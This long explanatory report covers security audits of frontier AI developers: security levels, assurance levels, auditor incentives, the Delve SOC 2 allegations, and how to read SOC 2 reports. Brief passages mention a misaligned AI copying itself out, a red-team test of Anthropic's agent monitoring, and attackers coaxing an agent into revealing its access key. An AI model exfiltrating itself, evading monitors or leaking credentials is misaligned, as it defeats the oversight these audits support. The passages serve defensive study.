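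The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. It is designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To resist such an attack, a developer would do its research on a network with no outside connections. The most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single building and running only approved, signed code. A physical device would limit how much data can leave an enclave, and someone would have to carry out anything larger on encrypted storage.

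Physical requirements like these are well suited to auditing, because it's easier to check that a building has no outside data line than to check that thousands of software permissions are correct. But the draft has the company's own chief security officer, or a site manager, accredit each facility, so the company would be assessing its own facilities unless it also brought in an outside auditor.

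Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. They also doubt that long-distance links, even encrypted ones, can be made safe from a state, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Their draft has no measures specifically against misaligned AI, although many of its measures against spies would also hinder an AI that tried to copy itself out.

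In 2024, RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve. The Security Level 5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and its draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice still falls short, and that SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research unless developers change course. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, one of RAND's authors proposes a national program to speed up the work.

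Auditors also need an agreed method for testing SL5 systems by attacking them. MATS's page for prospective researchers, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists SL5 testing frameworks among the planned projects, along with a new version of the standard and work with NIST. For SL3 and SL4, which developers could reach sooner, auditors can start from RAND's lists.

### The levels developers claim

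*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3 but identifies some measures at Anthropic that are closer to SL4. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its devices, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but does so in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI. The SL3 estimate is reasonable, but it rests largely on what companies have chosen to publish.

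The same essay criticizes Anthropic's "low baseline security posture" after several lapses in early 2026. In the most serious, outsiders reached an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, through a contractor's access. According to the commentary on the August report, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and the model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody reached the weights. The incident suggests that contractors' accounts are a good place for an auditor to start, though it doesn't disprove an SL3 rating for the weights.

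Anthropic describes its protection by the types of attacker it covers, and does not claim a RAND level. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the company aimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and basic insiders. It excludes sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and state programs that specifically target Anthropic. This is close to SL3, but an auditor would have to define the terms more precisely, including whether "basic insiders" covers a cloud company's technicians, who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights.

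Anthropic excluded nation-states and sophisticated insiders from the scope of its August 2026 risk report, and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers. The report listed ten controls, among them two-person approval for access to the weights, but the public version withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which. In its safety roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". An auditor can check whether Anthropic makes the promised effort, but the promise does not cover how well the defenses would work.

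Other developers use security levels as targets. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. These recommendations reflect what the company thinks it will need and are not evidence that it has reached those levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, identifies model weight security as a common element.

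### Promised reviews and published findings

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required plans to audit both the design and the implementation of its security program. In May 2025, the company reported that outside auditors had examined an early design and "revealed important suggestions" for improving it. It didn't describe the suggestions. It also counted its SOC 2 and ISO audits towards the requirement, although neither involves trying to steal the weights. The company said outside teams regularly simulate attacks.

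Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how reviewers are chosen, when they work, what they can access, and what their reviews should contain. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. A review could be useful because these reports describe security controls as well as models. But reviewing a report is what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, and the reviewers may never test the controls.

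Anthropic's roadmap also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The full list isn't public, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company succeeds. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the same newsletter, objects that roadmap items are public goals rather than commitments. The objection seems fair, since Anthropic says the roadmap can change and has already moved one security deadline by more than four months.

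Two Anthropic results from October 2026 are easy to mistake for evidence that its model weights are well protected. The company announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", meaning a team or system that attacks its own defenses. Its automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, but the target was a set of filters that block questions about biological weapons. The result is impressive but has no bearing on theft of the weights. Anthropic also built prototypes of isolated research environments to find out how much they would slow people down, but it put much less work into the physical security they would need.

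METR has carried out something closer to an attack-based audit. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company's checks had missed, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This test again did not target the weight store, though the monitoring could help catch an agent that tried to steal the weights.

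The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. It urges Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up ways of auditing its safety framework. The panel relied on public material and a company survey, so its judgments are about what companies have promised. None of the published findings shows whether outside testers have ever gained access to a frontier developer's weights.

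### How good the evidence is

RAND's security levels grade a developer's defenses, while the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence behind an audit's conclusion. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbered from weak to strong.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Would probably miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
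| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; a few internal documents; some key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
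| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with fast investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, even over small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted encryption | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with fast investment |

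The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels cover safety as well as security, and much of an AAL-1 audit consists of testing a model's behavior through an API, which reveals almost nothing about where the developer keeps the weights. An AAL-1 audit of weight security would have to rely on documents, interviews and the company's own statements. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and at AAL-3 they would directly verify all the important security measures.

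Suppose a team spends six weeks reading Larkfield's documents and finds nothing to contradict its claim to meet SL3. Larkfield then has an SL3 claim with AAL-1 evidence. Another team spends five months at Calder Labs, where it inspects logs, interviews staff and attempts several break-ins. It concludes that Calder would stop an opportunist but not a crime syndicate, which is an SL2 finding with AAL-2 evidence. Larkfield claims a higher level of security, but the evidence for Calder's level is stronger. A government that needs SL3 shouldn't rely on either company yet, because the audit found that Calder falls short of SL3 and Larkfield might also fall short.

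By the same reasoning, the public estimate that frontier companies are at about SL3 doesn't reach even AAL-1, because its author had no inside access. A high assurance level also doesn't mean that a company's security is good, since an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that it is terrible. Even an excellent break-in test can produce weak evidence about a company as a whole if the company chose the one system that the testers were allowed to attack.

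### Cost, scarce experts and the auditor as a way in

Cost is a weak objection to such audits for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost about 1.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. For a developer with $20 million in revenue, however, the same audit would cost 5% of revenue. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to the danger, with targeted confirmation perhaps enough for models far from any dangerous threshold. The same principle could apply to security.

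The fee may also be a smaller burden than the disruption to the developer's work. An audit takes up the time of the engineers who understand the system, and fixing the problems it finds can slow everyone's work for years. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly hinder productivity and collaboration. Automation might make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough checks as the stakes rise.

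A shortage of experts is a stronger objection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Fewer still can imitate an intelligence agency, and RAND wants testers with that kind of experience at SL4. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, with accreditation to maintain standards. This would make better use of existing experts but wouldn't quickly produce more.

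Auditors can partly make up for the shortage by giving testers what a state would have bought or discovered. If a foreign agency might know of a secret flaw in Larkfield's login software, the testers needn't spend a year looking for it. Larkfield can give them the access that such a flaw would provide, and they can test whether the remaining defenses stop them. This doesn't reproduce a billion-dollar operation. An auditor who has tested up to SL3 should say so and not guess about SL5.

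The auditor can also become a new route of attack. RAND's list of ways to reach the weights includes going through suppliers with access to information and people with approved access, and an auditor may be both. A firm that audits several developers would hold descriptions of all their defenses, making it a very attractive target for spies. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* accepts that outside access needs protection but recommends that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

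For weight security, the danger is manageable because the testers rarely need access to the real weights. They can try to steal a decoy instead, working on Larkfield's premises and leaving their notes on its machines. If even that seems too risky, Larkfield's engineers can type the commands while the testers watch. Larkfield should also include the auditors' accounts in its list of accounts that can reach the weights, and close them within a day of the end of the work, as it does for anyone else who leaves.

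## Choosing an auditor and checking its work

Larkfield AI, the invented developer, now has to hire the firm that will audit it. Its managers can ask several firms for proposals, choose one, negotiate the fee and switch firms the next year if they dislike the result. The customers who will rely on the report take no part in this. An auditor that wants to keep Larkfield as a client therefore has a reason to accept a weak explanation for an exception, or to avoid asking about the research cluster.

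Auditors also have reasons to be strict, since a firm that signs a false report can lose its license and its reputation. But these deterrents work best when bad reports are discovered, and SOC 2 reports circulate privately, so a weak one may never reach a reader who would notice its flaws.

Software vendors have complicated auditors' incentives. Dozens of companies now sell tools that help clients collect evidence for a SOC 2 examination. Used well, the tools save time, because an auditor can pull records directly from the client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. But the Journal of Accountancy reports that some vendors refer their customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Suppose a vendor sends one firm 300 clients a year and advertises that nobody fails. If the firm reports a serious problem at Larkfield, it risks losing all 300 clients.

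### License and peer review

Larkfield should first check the firm's license. State laws reserve SOC 2 examinations for licensed CPAs, as Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). Larkfield can search the state board of accountancy's register for the firm and the person who will sign the report, using the exact legal name that will appear on it. If a vendor promises "US-based auditors", Larkfield should still ask where the testers work and who supervises them. For an ISO certificate, Larkfield should check the certifier's accreditation instead.

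The next thing to check is the firm's peer review, in which outside accountants examine its work. The AICPA (2025) requires firms in its program to have a review every three years. The reviewer of a firm that does SOC 2 work interviews staff, tests a cross-section of one year's engagements, and rates the firm's quality controls as pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. The cross-section must include at least one SOC 1 or SOC 2 engagement, so a firm could pass after a review that covered one SOC 1 engagement and no SOC 2 work.

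The AICPA tells the public whether a firm is in the program, when it last had a review accepted and what period that review covered. It normally keeps the rating confidential unless the firm agrees to release it. Larkfield should ask the firm for the full report and the number of SOC 2 files the reviewer read, which a firm that passed has little reason to withhold.

A new firm may have no peer review result yet, because its first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, argues that buyers often mistake enrollment for a good result. He adds that the same people can close one firm and open another, which restarts the 18 months. Most new firms have honest reasons for being new, but Larkfield should ask what the partners did before.

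### Staff and experience

A firm also needs enough people for the work it sells. If ten examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and the firm signs 1,000 reports, each report gets an average of 18 hours. The Type 2 examination of Larkfield's 60 controls involved 680 items, so even if the examiners spent all 18 hours on testing, they would have about 95 seconds per item and no time for planning or writing. Larkfield should ask how many reports the firm signed last year, how many examiners it employs, and how many hours it has budgeted for this job.

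Experience with payroll companies is weak evidence that an examiner can audit a research cluster. Before signing, Larkfield can ask the examiner how they would sample transfers out of the weight store. A good answer starts from the storage system's log, not the approval forms. Larkfield could also ask how they would handle the automated accounts that schedule training jobs, or an AI agent that acts under an engineer's name. The audit firm can bring in a specialist for these questions, but Larkfield should meet that specialist, because the partner who makes the sale may never look at the cluster.

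### Independence, price and timetable

An auditor must be independent of the company it examines. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, for example, an accountant's independence is impaired if they own a direct financial interest in the client or are one of its directors. Advising the client can also create a conflict. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* warns that auditors who also sell "readiness services", meaning help preparing for the audit, may end up reviewing their own work.

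Independence from the vendor is harder to judge because the conflict is usually in a contract that the client never sees. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) applies the AICPA's ethics code to these contracts. The auditor must set its own fee, so a vendor that sells a package including the examination, and decides what the examination costs, may impair the auditor's independence. Other terms can also cause trouble:

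- a deadline that ignores how much evidence the auditor needs
- a right for the vendor to watch the audit work or sit in on meetings with the client
- a charge for access to evidence
- a "non-disparagement" clause that keeps the auditor from telling the client about a problem

An auditor who takes or pays a referral fee may have to disclose it to the client in writing. If the threat to independence is significant and no safeguard reduces it enough, the auditor has to turn the work down.

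Larkfield should ask who set the fee, whether money passes between the firm and the vendor, and what share of the firm's SOC 2 clients the vendor supplies. The last answer is probably the most useful, because a firm that gets 90% of its clients from a vendor has much more to lose by annoying it than a firm that gets 5%.

A low price can reflect good software or a simple system, so it doesn't prove that the work is poor. Larkfield can still divide the price by a plausible hourly rate and ask whether anyone could do the job in that time. It can also check whether the timetable is plausible. A well-prepared company might get a Type 1 report within weeks, but a Type 2 report can't be issued until the period it covers has ended. A promised result is a worse sign than speed or a low price, because an auditor can't know the outcome before testing anything. The AICPA's code may prohibit advertising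 a promised result, such as a "100% pass rate", even when the vendor places the ad on the auditor's behalf.

### Who can discipline an auditor

The AICPA can discipline its members, but only state boards can take away a license. Customers who relied on a bad report may be able to start that process themselves. Delaware Code's *§ 116. Complaints* (2025) allows any aggrieved person to complain about a firm that holds a permit, and requires the state to investigate and write a final report. Boards differ in how closely they watch for problems on their own initiative. *PROC Resources*, from the boards' national association, NASBA, describes "various degrees of monitoring" of whether firms comply with peer review.

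Penalties for auditors can be light. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes an accountant whom the AICPA accused of failing to gather enough evidence, document the work or plan the audit of an employee benefit plan. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The AICPA admonished him and required 21.5 hours of training, among other things. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) claims that no audit firm has faced meaningful discipline over SOC 2 work, despite repeated complaints. However, Probo sells compliance services and gains if buyers distrust its rivals, and some disciplinary work is not public. Even so, a firm might decide that the profit from hundreds of quick reports is worth the risk of a reprimand and a training course.

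### The allegations against Delve

The startup Delve sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to build it, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent.

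In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for one of those customers published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an analysis of the leaked files. It describes a sales call on which Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $13,000 and insisted it would lose money if it charged less. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver alleges that the customer got an automated scan instead.

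The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software. By itself, this shows only that the reports shared a template for the system description, and honest companies use templates too. The test results are more troubling. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. All 259 also stated that no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than one in 500,000. DeepDelver claims that the reports differed only in their signature, short company description, network diagram and staff chart.

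| Allegation | Evidence that DeepDelver offers | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before customers supplied their information | Draft reports with blank customer sections but finished tests, results and opinions | Signed reports, to see whether the auditors replaced the text |
| Delve supplied invented evidence | Ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents in customers' accounts | Board calendars and customers' messages with Delve |
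| Auditors signed without checking | More than 99% of customers in the past six months used one of two firms, and their drafts matched | The auditors' own notes and time records |
| Delve misled customers about who the auditors were | Firms sold as US-based that allegedly did the work in India | License records, contracts and the names of the people who did the tests |

Delve denies the allegations and says that auditors, not Delve, issue the audit reports. After the December email, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and that their reports remained valid. He blamed human error for the exposed spreadsheet and described the linked files as drafts. Delve also published an article claiming that no two customers' reports are the same.

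Software may properly fill a draft report with standard wording if an auditor later does the tests and writes the results. A draft that already gives test results for a company that hasn't yet described its system is harder to justify. But without the signed reports and the auditors' notes, an outsider can't tell how much checking took place between the draft and the signed report.

DeepDelver's allegations call for caution because the writer is anonymous and plainly angry with Delve. But DeepDelver posted the files so that others could repeat the counts. DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave its customers false answers, and people rarely invent admissions like that. Oliver has not verified the allegations but considers them specific enough to take seriously in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, which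 seems about right.

### What has been established

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public court ruling, regulator's charge or AICPA decision on whether the allegations are true. Corporate Compliance Insights calls them unproven. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company, but an investor can do that without establishing whether the allegations are true. According to ComplianceHub, one lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a supplier to AI developers, links Mercor with Delve and the software maker LiteLLM, but the claims in a lawsuit are also only allegations.

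The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members whose audits fell short of professional standards, who had not enrolled in peer review or who had no license. It may also refer firms to state boards. These measures apply to the auditors and not to the vendor, which is not an accounting firm and has no license or AICPA membership to lose. Any case against Delve itself would have to come from its customers, investors or the government.

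IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and trouble with regulators. Managers sign the assertion in a SOC 2 report, so any at Delve's customers who accepted minutes of a board meeting that never happened are partly responsible for what followed.

### The AICPA's response in 2026

The AICPA's magazine had raised the problem in February, before DeepDelver published. Its article on "fast and easy" reports quoted a director at the audit firm Schellman, who said any five reports from some firms would be the same except for the logo. Schellman competes with the cheap firms, but the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, a partner at another firm, gave a similar warning. In the April interview, Pawlicki maintained that most firms do the work properly, but she also said a boilerplate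 report signed by someone who did no testing has no value.

In May, the AICPA sent peer reviewers new guidance on SOC 2 risks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers often cannot spot these risks from one SOC 2 file. They should ask how a firm uses vendors' software, whether its timetables are reasonable, and whether it adapts each examination to the client. If the answers are worrying, they should pick several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes or tests are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning that it materially breaks professional standards. The firm is then more likely to receive a poor rating and to have to fix its procedures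 or hire an outsider to check its work.

AICPA staff planned, starting June 1, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and help them choose which files to examine. The AICPA also has experts recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge. A badge alone would add little, but some of its existing quality centers require members to make certain peer review documents public. If the new center did the same, Larkfield could read a firm's results without asking for them. Weak firms could choose not to join, but their absence would then be a useful warning.

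### Whether peer review could have caught it

An audit firm that did what DeepDelver alleges could sign hundreds of copied reports before its first peer review. If it joined the peer review program in January 2025, that review would ordinarily be due in July 2026, a year and a half later. After that, reviews would come every three years and generally cover one year each, so most of the work from the other two years would go unreviewed.

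The firm would also have considerable influence over its own review. It can choose its reviewer from among qualified firms, and it pays for the review, so the reviewer has the same incentive problem with the firm that the firm has with its clients. The firm also supplies the list of engagements, although it has to explain how it made sure the list was complete. It can learn up to three weeks in advance which files the reviewer wants, which gives it time to find its papers or, if it is dishonest, to write missing ones.

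Under the old minimum, the reviewer might open a single SOC 2 file, and copied text looks normal when there is no other file to compare it with. A good reviewer might still notice that the file contains no sign of real testing, but a file with invented evidence could look complete. The reviewer can't ask the client whether its board really met, because the rules forbid contact with the firm's clients.

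Comparing five reports is a large improvement. If every report is a copy, any two would reveal it. If half of them are copies and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two copies is 81%. But if only one report in ten is a copy, the chance falls to 8%, so the method would usually miss a firm that cuts corners for only a few clients. A dishonest firm could also use a language model to reword the same invented test for every client, making the copying harder to detect. Reviewers would then have to compare the evidence and the hours worked as well as the text.

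So peer review would probably have missed the alleged conduct, or found it late, under the old practice. The new guidance gives it a good chance of catching such conduct when the firm is reviewed, provided that the firm has enrolled and a qualified reviewer is available. The AICPA considers the supply of reviewers adequate, but reviewers doubt it, according to minutes of New York's peer review oversight committee published by NYSED (2025). One committee member said that many reviewers planned to stop when new quality management standards took effect.

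### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Under stricter peer review, the client still hires the auditor. Developers could instead pay into a fund run by a regulator, an insurer or an industry body, which would assign an auditor to each of them. A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence for this approach. Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, with inspectors rechecking some of their pollution readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than the ones whom factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories polluted less. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so the new source of payment may not explain all of the improvement. Inspectors can also recheck a pollution reading more easily than a judgment about who needs access to model weights.

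Whoever ran such a fund would have a lot of power. An industry body might assign lenient auditors to the members that pay most of its budget, and a government might use the audits to learn developers' secrets. Random assignment would also work badly when only a few firms understand the systems. Customers could pay the auditor instead, but each would be tempted to wait for another to pay. If each customer hired its own auditor, a developer wouldn't let them all inspect where it stores its model weights.

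Another proposal is to create an official overseer for the auditors. Auditors of US public companies have had one since 2002, when Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The PCAOB inspects audit firms, publishes part of what it finds, and can fine firms or bar them from the work. It inspects smaller firms only about every three years, no more often than peer review does. The main difference from peer review is that its inspectors don't depend on the firm for their fee and can punish what they find. A similar overseer for security audits would need a new law, money, and inspectors who understand AI infrastructure. The fixed costs of compliance could also drive out small, honest firms, leaving developers with fewer auditors. And if the overseer covered only CPA firms, a developer could avoid it by hiring an ISO certifier or a penetration tester instead.

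Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. An examiner who hopes to work at Larkfield next year may hesitate to embarrass it today. For public companies, US law already bars an audit firm from auditing a client whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. A long ban is harder to justify in AI security because it would exclude some of the few qualified people. A narrower rule could stop someone who recently left Larkfield from auditing Larkfield but let them audit Calder Labs. However, a former Larkfield engineer with valuable shares might not be neutral about a competitor.

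Larkfield doesn't have to wait for any of this. Its independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is being audited, could hire the auditor and sign a three-year contract that managers can't cancel over an unwelcome finding. Larkfield could also promise to tell customers whenever it changes auditors and whether it had disagreed with the previous one over the audit, as US public companies must tell their investors. A developer that made this promise and then switched to a more lenient auditor would have to disclose the dispute to the customers who rely on the audit.

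## Reading a report and deciding what it supports

A hospital that wants to use Larkfield AI's models to summarize patient notes has asked for Larkfield's SOC 2 Type 2 report. Such reports often run to dozens of pages, and much of the policy language is similar across companies. A careful buyer first checks what the auditor concluded, which months the audit covered, and which system it examined, because any of these could make the rest of the report irrelevant.

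Two AI organizations have published their own SOC 2 reports online, so anyone can see the usual wording. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) covers Studio, a data tool for machine learning teams. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform the nonprofit uses to test AI models, so it should interest developers that share unreleased models with METR.

### The opinion, the period and the system

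In Iterative's report, management's assertion comes before the auditor's letter and makes the same three points in almost the same words, so a hurried reader could mistake one for the other. The hospital should find the page the accounting firm signed. If the opinion is qualified, the auditor explains why, and the hospital has to decide whether it depends on the part that failed.

The reader next checks the dates. Iterative's auditor tested controls from September 9 to December 9, 2024, and signed on March 25, 2025, so the evidence was at least three and a half months old when the first customer could read it. METR's auditor took four and a half months to sign. METR's managers covered part of that gap with short notes, which reported no significant incidents since the testing and a move to new evaluation software.

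The hospital then compares the system's name with the product it is buying. Iterative's auditor examined "its Studio system", but the company says in its description that its primary focus is now a newer product, DataChain. A DataChain customer should ask in writing whether the opinion covers it. A buyer can also check the incidents and significant changes disclosed in the description against the news.

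METR's description of its audited platform excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. METR (2026) later disclosed that in March 2026, attackers broke into a server that a researcher had personally set up to run AI agents. A flaw in the researcher's app had silently disabled its login. The attackers asked an agent to reveal its access key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR found no sign that they reached anything sensitive. The server was outside the audited platform, so the theft doesn't contradict the report. But a developer who had noticed the exclusion could have asked METR which keys researchers kept outside the platform.

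### Suppliers and the customer's own controls

Both companies carve out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts their systems, so their auditors did not test it. The opinions also depend on AWS having its own controls in place. METR's auditor found the controls suitably designed "if the subservice organization applied the complementary controls" that METR assumed. METR assumed that AWS guards its data centers and destroys old hardware. If AWS did neither, the auditor's opinion could still be correct, but METR's customers would be less safe than they thought.

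The hospital should therefore ask for the report on any carved-out supplier that will hold its notes. AWS has one, in which Schoenfeld counted 92 controls (*Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*). The hospital needs to check that the supplier's report covers the right service and roughly the same months as Larkfield's, and that the auditor tested the controls Larkfield assumes the supplier has in place. If the supplier won't share its report with the hospital, Larkfield can at least explain what it found in its own copy.

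With the inclusive method, Larkfield's report would include the supplier's controls and test results. This is better for the hospital, but the supplier has to cooperate. A small labelling contractor may agree, while a cloud company with thousands of customers is unlikely to let in an auditor for each of them.

Some important suppliers fall under neither method. Iterative uses GitHub to store its code and control deployment, but its auditor's letter mentions only cloud hosting as an outside service. Anyone who controls the deployment pipeline can change the product. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* notes that companies have often treated makers of such tools as low or medium risk, and argues that these suppliers now need the scrutiny once reserved for data centers. The hospital should check which items on the list of software could change the product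 or read the hospital's notes.

The report may also assume that customers run certain controls themselves, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. Iterative's system needs some of them, and its auditor did not evaluate whether customers had them. METR's managers say its system needs none. Larkfield's list might require the hospital to close its former employees' accounts, keep its access keys secret and review who has administrator rights. A departed hospital manager could still be able to log in and read patient notes even if every control at Larkfield is working. Someone at the hospital should put a name and a date beside each item before the contract starts.

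### Three late removals in a sample of 25

Larkfield's previous report recorded one departed engineer whose account stayed open for nine days, and management promised to repair the link between the payroll and login systems. The new report, also with an unqualified opinion, contains this invented entry:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | Larkfield closes the accounts of employees and contractors within one day of their departure |
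| Test | Picked 25 of the 150 departures from January to June and compared each departure time with the time the login service closed the account |
| Result | Exception: in 3 of 25 cases, the account closed 2, 9 and 41 days after departure |
| Management's response | The three people were contractors. Larkfield has reminded managers to report departures promptly |

Three in 25 is 12%, which suggests about 18 late closures among the 150 departures, though the true number could plausibly be as high as 40. The increase from one case to three shows that the promised repair was not enough. It doesn't prove that the control got worse, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

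The problem is probably concentrated among contractors, which the average doesn't show. If five of the 25 sampled people were contractors, then three of those five kept their access too long and none of the 20 employees did. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the likely cause is that payroll omits contractors, so a link between the payroll and login systems would never have closed their accounts. Management's response relies on managers remembering to report departures, the same process that left the accounts open.

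The hospital should ask Larkfield:

- What could each of the three accounts open, and did that include customers' notes?
- Did anyone use them after the person left, and which records show this?
- Has Larkfield compared all 150 departures with the login records, and how many were late?
- What closes a contractor's account now if the manager forgets, and has anyone independent tested it?

Suppose Larkfield replies that it checked all 150 and found 16 accounts that were closed late, all belonging to contractors. None of those accounts could open customer data, nobody had logged in to them, and contractors' accounts now expire on the last day of the contract. The hospital can then reasonably rely on the report for its patient notes and check the same control next year. But if Larkfield deletes login records after 30 days, nobody can tell whether anyone logged in to the account during the first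 part of the 41 days. If that account could open patient notes, the hospital should not rely on the report.

An advertising agency that uploads only published slogans could accept either answer. A government worried about model weights should be stricter than the hospital, because Larkfield's contractors have accounts on the research cluster.

Customers should also not rely on a report, whatever the auditor's opinion, if the description leaves out the product they are buying, or if a carved-out supplier will hold their data and nobody can provide evidence about that supplier. They may still be able to buy the product. The hospital could remove patients' names before sending notes, or make the purchase depend on a test of its own.

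Exceptions are hard to compare between companies because each auditor tests the company's own rule. METR gives itself three days to remove access when someone leaves. Under that rule, Larkfield's two-day case would have been on time, leaving two exceptions. A company that promised to act within 60 days would have had none. *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, from Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, reports an audit with "no exceptions identified". A few exceptions under demanding rules may be a better sign than none under easy ones.

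### How the evidence ages

Both public reports contain a warning about projecting their conclusions into the future, because conditions change and people may stop following procedures. Under the AICPA notice in Iterative's report, a company may still display the SOC logo for 12 months after the report's date. Iterative could therefore have shown it until March 2026, more than 15 months after the last day its auditor tested.

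When a report ends before the period a customer needs covered, the supplier often provides a bridge letter. In an example from Linford & Co, an accounting firm, a customer's financial year runs to December but its supplier's report covers only the first nine months. The supplier's management writes a letter about the other three, typically stating whether it knows of any significant changes to its controls.

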